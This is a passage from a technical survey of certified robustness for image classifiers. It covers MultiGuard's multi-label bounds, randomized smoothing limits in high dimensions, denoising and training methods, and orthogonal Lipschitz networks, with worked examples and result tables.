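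Consider a group of u true labels whose clean probabilities add up to A. Under attack, their probabilities still add up to at least k′ · Φ( Φ⁻¹(A/k′) − R/σ ). The strongest label in a group is at least as strong as the average, so one of them keeps a probability of at least

(k′/u) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(A/k′) − R/σ ).

### The condition, term by term

Let a₁ ≥ … ≥ a_t be the clean probabilities of the true labels and b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … those of the false labels. Write s = k − e + 1 for the number of places that false labels would have to take. MultiGuard certifies e if the larger of

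- Φ( Φ⁻¹(a_e) − R/σ ) and
- max over u from 1 to t − e + 1 of (k′/u) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(A_u/k′) − R/σ )

exceeds the smaller of

- Φ( Φ⁻¹(b_s) + R/σ ) and
- min over v from 1 to s of (k′/v) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(B_v/k′) + R/σ ).

Here A_u = a_e + … + a_(e+u−1) and B_v = b_(s−v+1) + … + b_s. (Two lines of the published proof print a maximum over v, but the theorem and the derivation both have a minimum.)

The terms with a_e and b_s are the ordinary single-label bounds. If the t − e + 1 weakest true labels are missing, the strongest of them has clean probability a_e. If the s strongest false labels are in the set, the weakest of them has clean probability b_s. The other two terms apply the same comparison to groups of labels. Each term is a valid bound by itself, so the theorem can use the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

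As e increases, the lower bound can only fall and the upper bound can only rise, so a program can find the largest certified e by binary search. If e = 1 fails, the certified intersection size is 0.

When the probabilities are known exactly, the group terms help only for groups of more than k′ labels. In a group of k′ or fewer labels, f can return all of them for the same noisy copy, so a high probability for one doesn't limit the others. The theorem needs separate single-label terms when k′ is above 1 because a group term for one label gives a weaker bound. It allows that label to fill all k′ places in f's set, which is impossible.

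A small example shows the gain. Let σ = R = 0.5, k′ = 1 and k = 3. Suppose two true labels have clean probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, and three false labels have 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. The table gives the best bound of each kind.

| Labels to certify | True labels, singly | True labels, jointly | False labels, singly | False labels, jointly | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.130 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.188 | Yes |
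| e = 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.290 | 0.251 | No |

Before the attack, the two true labels together have 80% of the votes. The perturbation can reduce this to 43.7% at worst, so one of them keeps at least 21.9%. The three false labels can then have at most 56.3% together, so the weakest of them has at most 18.8%. They cannot all overtake both true labels, so at least one true label stays in the set. The single-label bounds are too weak to show this, because they guarantee the better true label only 13.0%, less than the false labels might reach.

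For e = 2, the attacker needs to remove only the weaker true label from the prediction. That label's probability may fall to 8.3%, while two false labels may each reach 25.1%, so MultiGuard cannot certify that both true labels remain.

In this case, MultiGuard certifies both true labels up to a radius of 0.29 and at least one up to 0.55, where all five labels could tie at 20%. Applying the top-k theorem to each true label separately also certifies both up to 0.29, but at least one only up to 0.36.

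### Limits on every probability at once

CERTIFY needs only one confidence limit, but MultiGuard needs a lower limit for every true label and an upper limit for every false label, all of which must hold at once. It computes each limit with the Clopper–Pearson method from n_i, the number of the n noisy copies for which f's set contains label i. With c possible labels, a Bonferroni correction allows each limit a failure probability of α/c, so the chance that any limit fails is at most α, even though the counts for different labels depend on one another.

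The limits are quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. If Beta(q; y, z) stands for the q-quantile with parameters y and z, they are

lower limit for a true label i: Beta( α/c; n_i, n − n_i + 1 ),

upper limit for a false label j: Beta( 1 − α/c; n_j + 1, n − n_j ).

The top-k paper gives these parameters, but the MultiGuard paper prints n_j and n − n_j + 1 for the upper limit, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeats them. The printed parameters give the correct limit for one vote fewer, so the limit is slightly too low, and it is undefined for a label with no votes. With n = 1,000, α = 0.001 and 20 labels, a label with one vote should get an upper limit of 0.0124, but the printed parameters give 0.0099. If a false label's true probability were just above 0.0099, it would exceed the computed limit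 with probability about 0.0005, ten times the permitted 0.00005. In most cases the error changes the limit by only 0.001 to 0.003, so it would hardly change the published accuracies even if the experiments contained it.

Adding the separate upper limits for a group of false labels can overstate the group's total probability. All the label probabilities sum to k′, so the false labels' total cannot exceed k′ minus the sum of the true labels' lower limits. MultiGuard uses the smaller of these two bounds.

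Bounding many probabilities at once takes more samples. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies give exactly the vote shares of the worked case, with 20 possible labels and α = 0.001. The lower bounds for the true labels then add up to only about 0.68, and MultiGuard certifies neither label at R = 0.5. By the same calculation, it needs about 16,000 copies to certify one of them.

For top-k predictions, Jia and colleagues rejected two textbook methods for computing simultaneous confidence limits. One requires at least five expected votes per label, which many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels don't get, and the other guarantees its confidence level only approximately. They also compared the Bonferroni limits with CERTIFY's shortcut of estimating only p_l. The Bonferroni limits worked better at small radii, but the shortcut worked better at large radii because p_l is then so high that little probability is left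 for the other labels.

Returning several labels also takes more evidence than returning one. The top-k version of PREDICT compares each of the k leading labels with the next one down and abstains if any of these pairs is too close. It therefore abstains on a near tie between first and second place, even though their order does not affect which labels are returned.

### Results on photographs

Jia and colleagues tested MultiGuard on photographs from VOC 2007 (20 possible labels), MS-COCO (80) and NUS-WIDE (81). They certified 500 randomly chosen images from each dataset, using 1,000 noisy copies per image and σ = 0.5. They had trained the base classifiers on noisy images, with a loss function that keeps the many absent labels from outweighing the few present ones.

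Three scores, each averaged over the test images, summarize the results. Certified precision is e/k, the guaranteed share of returned labels that are true. Certified recall is e/t, the guaranteed share of true labels that the classifier returns. The certified F1 score, 2e/(t + k), combines the two. The table shows the scores for VOC 2007 at R = 0.5, with k′ = 1 and k = 3.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
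|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k theorem, one true label at a time | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the group terms | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

MultiGuard certifies an average of 0.94 true labels per photograph, compared with 0.73 for the top-k theorem. Precision looks low partly because g always returns three labels, which limits precision to 33% for a photograph with one true label.

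Without its group terms, MultiGuard does slightly worse than the older theorem, which already groups rivals. MultiGuard's gain therefore depends on these terms, as in the worked case. Jia and colleagues removed the terms for true and false labels together, so the experiment does not separate the effect of each set.

A larger k′ improved the scores at R = 0 but made them fall faster as R grew. Jia and colleagues attribute the faster fall to the larger range of attacks that a larger k′ allows. The fixed size of f's set probably contributes too, because on a photograph with one true label, f has to include at least k′ − 1 false labels every time, which gives those labels a high probability before any attack. A larger k raised recall. It lowered precision on clean images but slowed the decline in precision under attack.

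### Watermarks and patches

Later certificates for several outputs suggest that the best way to treat them jointly depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues study image watermarks, strings of bits that an image generator hides in its pictures so that a decoder can recognize the pictures later. They want to guarantee that no perturbation below a given L2 norm can erase or forge a watermark. In most of their tests, the watermark has 30 bits, and the detector accepts an image if at least 83% of the decoded bits are correct.

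They compare three ways of smoothing the decoder. The simplest takes a separate majority vote on each bit. Another uses MultiGuard's theorem, with the positions of the 1s as the true labels. If 15 of the 30 bits are 1 and g returns 15 positions, each true position that g misses makes two bits wrong, because g returns a wrong position in its place. A certificate then requires e = 13.

The third method gave the best certificates. The detector has the correct watermark, so it can compute the share of correct bits in each noisy copy and take the median. The half-space bound then applies to this one number. Under a perturbation of length R, the median cannot fall below the Φ(−R/σ) quantile of the clean values, which is the 16th percentile when R = σ. Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the method's use of correlations between bits. The same approach can't certify a photograph classifier's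 accuracy on new images, because it requires the true labels in advance.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) addresses an attack that MultiGuard does not cover, in which the attacker replaces a small patch of the image with arbitrary content. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so the number of returned labels can vary from image to image. It certifies the answers with an existing method for single-label classifiers.

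The method then uses the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose that "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner and "person" only to one near the top. None of the three labels can be certified alone, but no single patch can remove all three. For every position of the patch, the method counts the vulnerable labels, and the highest count is the most that an attacker can remove. MultiGuard instead relies on the limited number of labels that f can return for each noisy copy.

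On MS-COCO, with patches of up to 2% of the image area, checking positions raised the certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%. Average precision summarizes precision over all levels of recall. On clean images, the defended classifier reached 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for the undefended one.

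## 2019 to 2023: what clean label probabilities cannot show

The half-space bound works for any architecture because it uses only the clean label probabilities. As a result, two networks with the same probabilities at x get the same certified radius, even if one resists much larger perturbations. From 2019 on, researchers worked out how far the certified radius can fall short and tried to reduce the shortfall by using more information about the network.

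### No larger radius follows from the probabilities

Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius R is the largest that can be certified from the clean label probabilities alone. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same clean probabilities but its smoothed version does not return A at x + δ.

The classifier assigns label A to the worst-case half-space of clean probability p_A, which extends in the direction opposite to the perturbation, and label B to a half-space of clean probability p_B on the other side. The two don't overlap because p_A + p_B ≤ 1, and the remaining labels share the strip between them. For this classifier, the lower bound for A and the upper bound for B are the exact label probabilities under attack, so B is more likely than A when the perturbation is longer than R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified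 radius is 0.64, and a perturbation of length 0.7 reduces A's probability to 45% and raises B's to 55%.

Requiring the lower limit for p_A and the upper limit for p_B to add up to at most 1 does not exclude any useful case. The true probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but safe limits can. When they do, the defender can replace the upper limit for p_B with 1 minus the lower limit for p_A, which gives a larger radius.

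A given network may still be robust far beyond R. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example on a line, with σ = 1 and x = 0. The base classifier f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. With noise added to x, f returns A 54% of the time, so the certified radius is 0.1. But the probability of A is lowest at x and rises in either direction, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. Slightly widening the band for B can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero while the true radius stays infinite.

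Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with two labels, the radius is exact and smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged. More than half of the Gaussian noise around x falls on the same side of the boundary as x, so g(x) = f(x) for every σ. Moving x slightly further than R straight towards the boundary therefore changes the prediction.

Deep networks lie somewhere between these cases, and Cohen and colleagues used an attack to find out where. They certified the predictions of a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, then searched for adversarial examples within 1.5R and 2R of each correctly classified image, where R is the image's certified radius. The attack succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5R and 53% at 2R, so for about half of the images, the certified radius is more than half of the true one. The other 47% may be more robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial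 example. Sampling error also accounts for some of the gap between the certified and true radii.

### What happens in high dimensions

An L2 radius guarantees less per pixel as images get larger. Suppose an attacker may change every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by up to r. The longest such perturbation has L2 norm r√d, with d = 150,528, so a certificate of radius 0.5 covers all of them only if

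r ≤ 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013 ≈ 0.33/255.

This is a third of the smallest step in a stored image. Raising every value by one step gives an L2 norm of 1.52, three times the certified radius. The certificate covers one-step changes to any 16,256 values, about 11% of the total. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius allows a change of 2.3/255 in every value.

In February 2020, several groups published proofs that severely limit how much a different kind of noise could improve guarantees against such attacks. The proofs use the ℓp norm, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), which is the L2 norm for p = 2 and approaches the largest single change, the ℓ∞ norm, as p grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each coordinate. It proves that, for a large class of such distributions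 and p > 2, the largest ℓp radius a defender can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as in the conversion above. The limit is even tighter for uniform noise inside an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit for every noise distribution, provided that the defender uses the same distribution for all inputs and relies only on label probabilities. The noise must hide every perturbation of ℓp norm up to some ε, but still allow some base classifier to tell apart any two inputs at an ℓp distance of 1 or more. For p > 2, these requirements conflict more as the input dimension d grows, by a factor of order d^(1/2 − 1/p).

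Gaussian noise shows where the factor comes from, because how well it hides a change depends only on the change's L2 length. A perturbation of ℓ∞ norm ε can change every coordinate by ε, which gives it an L2 length of ε√d. Two inputs at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 may differ in a single coordinate, so their L2 distance may be only 1. Per unit of ℓ∞ norm, the noise therefore has to hide changes √d times as long as some that it has to preserve. For a 224 by 224 color image, that factor is 388. With p = 2 the factor is 1 in every dimension, so the L2 radius of Gaussian smoothing avoids this decay.

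Yang and colleagues also describe a concurrent result by Blum and colleagues, who showed that, under mild conditions, noise that protects against ℓp perturbations with p > 2 must have large values in individual coordinates. For example, certifying a change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 image requires an L2 radius of 12.2. Even with p_A = 0.99, Gaussian noise needs σ = 5.2 to certify that radius, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues regard Blum's result as indirect evidence because it limits the noise and not the classification itself.

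Their theorem also does not fully establish their conclusion that label probabilities alone cannot support useful ℓ∞ certificates at radii of order 1/√d or more. It requires the noise to preserve differences in a single pixel, but recognizing a photograph rarely depends on one pixel. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image produces a 56 by 56 image and reduces the noise level from σ to σ/4. If the large image is an enlarged copy of the small one, a base classifier that averages first can handle four times the noise and achieve four times the L2 radius. Since √d is also four times as large, the per-pixel guarantee stays the same.

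*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that p_A is almost constant across datasets in practice, so as images get larger, the L2 radius stays about the same and the guarantee per pixel shrinks.

Changing the noise does help against ℓ1 perturbations. At an ℓ1 radius of 1.5 on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 46% of images with uniform noise and 31% with Laplace noise. For L2, they tried several other distributions that are equally strong in every direction, and none did better than the Gaussian. They suggest two ways past the ℓ∞ barrier: collecting more information about the base classifier, or randomizing the input in some way other than adding noise from the same distribution to every input. More information can improve L2 certificates too, because it can rule out some of the classifiers that fit the clean probabilities, and the worst of those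 that remain is at least as robust as the worst before.

### Scores in place of votes

A vote discards how confident the network was. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) instead averages the network's scores over the noise and certifies that the average for the predicted label stays above a chosen threshold. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the defender knows only their average, the worst case is a classifier that gives a score of 1 inside a half-space and 0 outside it.

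Kumar and colleagues add the distribution of the scores as a constraint. For a list of levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n, they estimate the probability q_j that the score on a noisy copy is at least s_j. The half-space bound applies to each of these probabilities, so under a perturbation of length R the average score is at least

Σ over j of (s_j − s_(j−1)) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(q_j) − R/σ ), with s₀ = 0.

In the new worst case, the score falls from 1 to 0 in steps along the direction of the attack, instead of dropping all at once.

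Suppose every noisy copy gets a score of 0.55, σ = 0.5, and the average has to stay above one half. The average alone certifies a radius of 0.06. If the defender knew the whole distribution of scores exactly, the radius would be infinite, because Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, the defender can show only that at least 99.4% of noisy copies get this score, which certifies a radius of 0.58.

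On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues found that using the distribution of scores gave clearly higher certified accuracy than using the average alone, for instance at a radius of 0.25. They were comparing two certificates for average scores, so the new one may not improve on voting. In the example, all the copies vote for A, so CERTIFY would return a radius of 1.9. The new certificate's advantage is that it guarantees a level of confidence. Kumar and colleagues found that the radius from voting had little to do with confidence, and some ImageNet images had a radius above 0.9 but a score below 0.1.

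### The slope at the clean input

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) uses both the votes and the slope of p_A at x, which is how fast p_A changes as the input moves. The half-space has the steepest slope possible for a given p_A, 0.35 per unit of distance when p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. If the network's slope is smaller, the network cannot be the half-space, and some of the region where it returns other labels must lie on the side of x that the attack moves away from.

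The worst region for A is now a slab between two parallel planes, at distance aσ ahead of x in the direction of the attack and bσ behind it. The clean probability and the slope determine a and b:

Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1 = p_A and φ(a) − φ(b) = σ · ‖∇p_A‖₂,

where ∇p_A is the vector of slopes along the coordinates and φ is the standard normal density. The certified radius is R = σr, where r solves Φ(a − r) + Φ(b + r) − 1 = ½.

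With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a network with the steepest possible slope keeps the old radius of 0.64. The radius rises to 0.71 at half that slope and to 0.82 at a slope of zero. The relative gain is larger when the vote is close. At p_A = 0.6, a slope of zero raises the radius from 0.13 to 0.34. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the new radius is never smaller than the old one and equals it only for linear classifiers.

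Estimating the whole vector of slopes would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet image, because the number of copies needed grows in proportion to d. The L2 radius depends only on the vector's length, which can be estimated with far fewer copies. Mohapatra and colleagues used 200,000 per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet.

They tested the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, and L2 certified accuracy improved only marginally. This suggests that the measured slopes were close to the maximum, that the confidence limits on them were too wide, or that most of the votes were too one-sided for the slope to matter. The improvement was larger for ℓ1 perturbations and for attacks that change only the red values of an image. These attackers cannot move freely in the direction in which p_A falls fastest, and the certified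 region extends farther in every other direction.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the derivatives of all orders at x determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere. In theory, a certificate that uses all of these derivatives could therefore give the smoothed classifier's exact robust radius at x, and the limits on certificates based only on label probabilities would not apply to it. But estimating even the first derivative takes a lot of computation.

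### A second noise distribution

Double sampling, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, measures how often the network returns A under two noise distributions, P and Q. The smoothed classifier's prediction still depends only on P. The frequency under Q only helps to certify that prediction, by ruling out classifiers that match the frequency under P but not the one under Q.

For ImageNet, Q is the same noise as P, limited to vectors shorter than some length T. Suppose the network returns A on 60% of copies with noise P and on all copies with noise Q. The half-space that matches the 60% contains only part of the ball of radius T, so it is inconsistent with the 100%. All the errors must lie outside the ball. Under attack, A's probability is then at least the share of the noise that still lands inside the ball. In high dimensions, this share falls slowly as δ grows, because most of the noise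 is nearly perpendicular to δ.

Li, Zhang and colleagues prove an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d if the network makes no errors inside a ball that holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius that no longer shrinks with dimension. The proof requires the noise distribution P to be a generalized Gaussian, which has the same average squared length as ordinary Gaussian noise but puts more probability near the centre.

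A finite sample cannot show that a network makes no errors in a region. In simulations with realistic numbers of samples, most of the radius's growth with d disappeared, although the radius stayed above the ordinary one. The table gives certified accuracies for networks that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on noisy images. Each cell lists the result from the half-space bound, then the result from double sampling. Both use generalized Gaussian noise and 100,000 samples in total.

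| Dataset | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9%, 97.0% | 88.4%, 89.8% | 25.5%, 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3%, 42.7% | 18.9%, 20.6% | 4.1%, 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 47.0%, 48.4% | 33.2%, 35.3% | 13.7%, 18.7% |

Double sampling performs better throughout, especially at large radii. But Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the half-space bound gives similar or slightly higher accuracy. They point out that existing training methods are all designed for the half-space bound, and they expect training designed for double sampling to do better.

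With two labels, one additional distribution Q could reveal the exact robust radius only if it covered precisely the decision region of one label, and nobody knows that region for a deep network.

### Known symmetries

Some networks have symmetries by design. A classifier for three-dimensional point clouds, for example, may ignore the object's position and orientation. Schuchardt and Günnemann use these symmetries in the certificate. They prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves them, so if the smoothed classifier g returns the same label throughout a ball, it also returns that label for every shifted or rotated copy of the points in the ball.

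If shifting all the points together doesn't change a network's output, the defender can subtract the points' average displacement from δ before measuring its length. Moving each of 1,000 points by 0.1 in the same direction gives a perturbation of L2 norm 3.2, well outside a typical certified ball. After the subtraction, its length is zero, so the prediction is safe. If rotation doesn't change the output, the defender can rotate the attacked object to match the clean one as closely as possible and measure the remaining distance.

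This extends an existing certificate without changing the worst-case classifier. Schuchardt and Günnemann also restrict the worst case to classifiers with the same symmetry. They replace each input with one standard representative of all its shifted or rotated copies, then apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the distribution of the representatives. This gives the best certificate possible given p_A and the symmetry. In their experiments it could be much stronger than the simpler extension, but the two were close in practical settings with little noise.

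Ordinary image classifiers have few exact symmetries, but a defender can create some by discarding part of the input. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer and colleagues, 2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary. Changes along those directions cannot affect the prediction, so the certified region is much larger in volume. An attacker can still perturb the input along the remaining directions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower dimensions and proves a tight L2 radius for the original input.

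### Noise that depends on the input

So far, σ has been the same for every input. This is a compromise, because an image close to a decision boundary needs little noise, but more noise could give an image far from any boundary a larger certified radius. Several methods therefore make the noise level a function σ(x) of the input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that these methods lacked formal guarantees and that their certificates were unjustified.

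The half-space bound compares two Gaussians that differ only in their centres. If σ depends on the input, the attacked input gets noise of level σ(x + δ), so the Gaussians also differ in width. The quadratic terms in the likelihood ratio then don't cancel, so the worst-case region is no longer a half-space.

In high dimensions, even a small difference in noise level can make a certificate false. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of level 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 between draws. At level 0.55, the length is about 30.5. Consider a base classifier that returns A within distance 29 of the clean input x, and B elsewhere. If σ(x) = 0.5, A gets more than 99.9% of the votes at x, and the usual formula gives a radius above 1.5. If a tiny perturbation raises the noise level to 0.55, A gets less than 0.1% of the votes, so the certificate is false even though the perturbation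 hardly moved the centre of the noise.

The two Gaussians overlap well only if their widths differ by no more than about 1/√(2d), the relative variation in the length of the noise. This is 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and 0.2% for a 224 by 224 image. Súkeník and colleagues therefore required σ(x) to have a low semi-elasticity, which means a small relative change per unit of distance. Under this restriction, a certificate can allow for the worst noise level an attacker could cause, and they derived valid radii for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Their noise function reduced some of the problems of a fixed σ, but they concluded that its design still needed improvement.

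## 2019 to 2026: how much accuracy has been certified

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. With the half-space bound and the noise level σ fixed, it rises mainly when the base classifier f correctly labels more of the noisy copies of each input, so most of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 37% in 2019, and a 2025 smoothing method reached 64%.

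### The choice of noise level

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Random guessing among the 1,000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time. They chose the best σ for each radius, and larger radii needed more noise. At σ = 0.25 the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of clean images correctly, at 0.5 it managed 57%, and at 1.0 only 44%. (Their table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0, which is probably a misprint, since even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only 1.9 at that noise level.)

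The two-label formula certifies a radius r only if the classifier gives noisy copies of the image the right label with probability at least Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5, that is 97.7% of the copies at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. More noise lowers this requirement, but it also obscures more of the image, so the classifier labels fewer copies correctly.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, list results for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 that show where the advantage changes sides:

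| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.3% | 60.2% | 43.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 54.1% | 41.3% | 32.4% | 23.2% |

A list of the best result at each radius therefore usually describes several classifiers, while a deployed system must choose one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid this choice by letting σ vary with the input instead of fixing it globally. (It is unrelated to the similarly named 2024 method that smooths in lower dimensions.) Input-dependent noise can produce false certificates, but the usual formula stays valid if σ is provably constant throughout the certified ball. The main experiments choose σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10, and from 0.5 and 1.0 for ImageNet. The paper reports that the method performs well at both small and large radii, with modest extra computation.

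### Training for noise

The simplest way to raise the clean label probabilities is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, as Cohen and colleagues did. The theorem doesn't require this, but a network trained only on clean images gives unstable predictions on noisy ones. Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also point out that needing noise training makes the method less appealing, since a defender cannot simply certify a network that someone else trained.

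In the 2019 paper where they also proved the Lipschitz form of the bound, Salman and colleagues added an attack to the training. For each training image, they search a small L2 ball for the perturbation that most hurts the smoothed classifier. A count of votes has no useful gradient to guide the search, so they attack the average of f's scores over a few noisy copies. They then train f on noisy copies of the attacked image.

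This helps because the attack moves the noise towards inputs that f misclassifies. Correcting f on those inputs pushes its mistakes further from the clean image, so f misclassifies fewer noisy copies of that image and p_A rises. The certificate comes afterwards from the ordinary sampling procedure, so the attack does not have to find the worst perturbation.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) collects the published CIFAR-10 figures. Adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 63.4% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 39.6% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy for the classifier used at radius 0.5 also rose, from 75% to 80.1%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so some of the gain may come from other changes to the training.

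Two methods from 2020 train without the adversarial attack. MACER optimizes directly for a larger certified radius, and Consistency rewards a smoothed classifier for giving stable outputs near each image. They reached certified accuracies of 59.0% and 58.1% at radius 0.5, and came within two percentage points of adversarial training at radius 1.0.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and first passes the noisy image through a denoiser, a network trained to recover the clean image. The theorem applies to the two networks together as a single base classifier. The first version, in 2020, used denoisers trained for this purpose and certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, slightly fewer than plain noise training.

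In 2022 Carlini and colleagues replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise. Such a model trains on mixtures √s·x + √(1 − s)·Z, where Z is standard Gaussian noise and s sets how much of the image x is left. Its task is to estimate Z from the mixture. Smoothing produces x + σZ, which looks different, but if s = 1/(1 + σ²), multiplying the noisy copy by √s gives exactly one of these mixtures. A ready-made model can therefore process it without further training. If Ẑ is the model's estimate of the noise, subtracting it leaves

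x̂ = x + σ(Z − Ẑ).

The classifier then labels x̂. If the estimate were perfect, x̂ would be the clean image. Any error in the estimate appears in x̂ multiplied by σ.

Diffusion models normally generate pictures in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues denoise in one. Using more steps takes more computation and does not reliably help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) attributes a systematic loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet to the randomness that each additional step introduces.

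Hedayatnia and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier and certified 62% of images at radius 0.5 and 54% at 1.0 in their ImageNet tests. Cohen and colleagues had certified 49% and 37% in 2019. Some of the gain comes from the classifier rather than the denoising, since the newer classifier was a modern pretrained transformer and the 2019 one was a 50-layer convolutional network.

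The denoised image can still be wrong. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the distance between clean and denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew steadily with σ. At high noise levels, the denoiser has to fill in missing details, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had responded by training the classifier further on denoised images. For this extra training, Hedayatnia and colleagues draw random noise, run the denoiser and the classifier, then adjust the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. One adjustment per training image was enough in most of their experiments. Certification still uses ordinary random noise, so the guarantee is the usual one.

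| ImageNet certified accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Further training on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Further training with adjusted noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

These figures come from only 100 test images, so the 64% at radius 1.0 could be anywhere from about 54% to 73% on the full test set. At radius 2.0, the last two rows differ by a single image. The baseline may also be too low, because Hedayatnia and colleagues used a classifier with 87 million parameters, while the original set-up used one with 305 million, according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

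On CIFAR-10, the denoising methods do best at large radii. With the same 110-layer classifier for every smoothing method, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, seven points more than adversarial training without a denoiser. The two were almost equal at radius 0.5, and at 0.25 adversarial training was ahead, with 74.9% against 69.6% for the denoising method.

### Certificates from one run of the network

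The Lipschitz certificates of 2018 needed no sampling, but the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was usually far too large to certify a useful radius. Newer networks avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1 at any depth. One run of the network gives the class scores, and the certified radius is the margin between the top two divided by √2. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say that no currently known method gives a guarantee with less computation.

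The difficulty is to keep the matrices orthogonal during training without losing too much accuracy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each matrix from a freely trained matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so W is orthogonal whatever values V takes. For image layers, a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and the same construction is applied to each of those matrices. The network, BRONet, is also trained with a loss that gives less weight to an image once its margin is large enough. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have large margins everywhere, and this loss leaves more of the network's limited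 capacity for images whose margins are still small.

BRONet certified 37.6% of ImageNet images at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), compared with 35.3% for its predecessor. The loss accounted for 1.3 points of the improvement and the reflections for 0.5. Training on two million additional computer-generated images added another 3.1 points, more than the changes to the network and loss combined.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, concentrated on size. Instead of rebuilding each orthogonal matrix X from other parameters, they update it by multiplying it by a small rotation:

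X ← X · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A.

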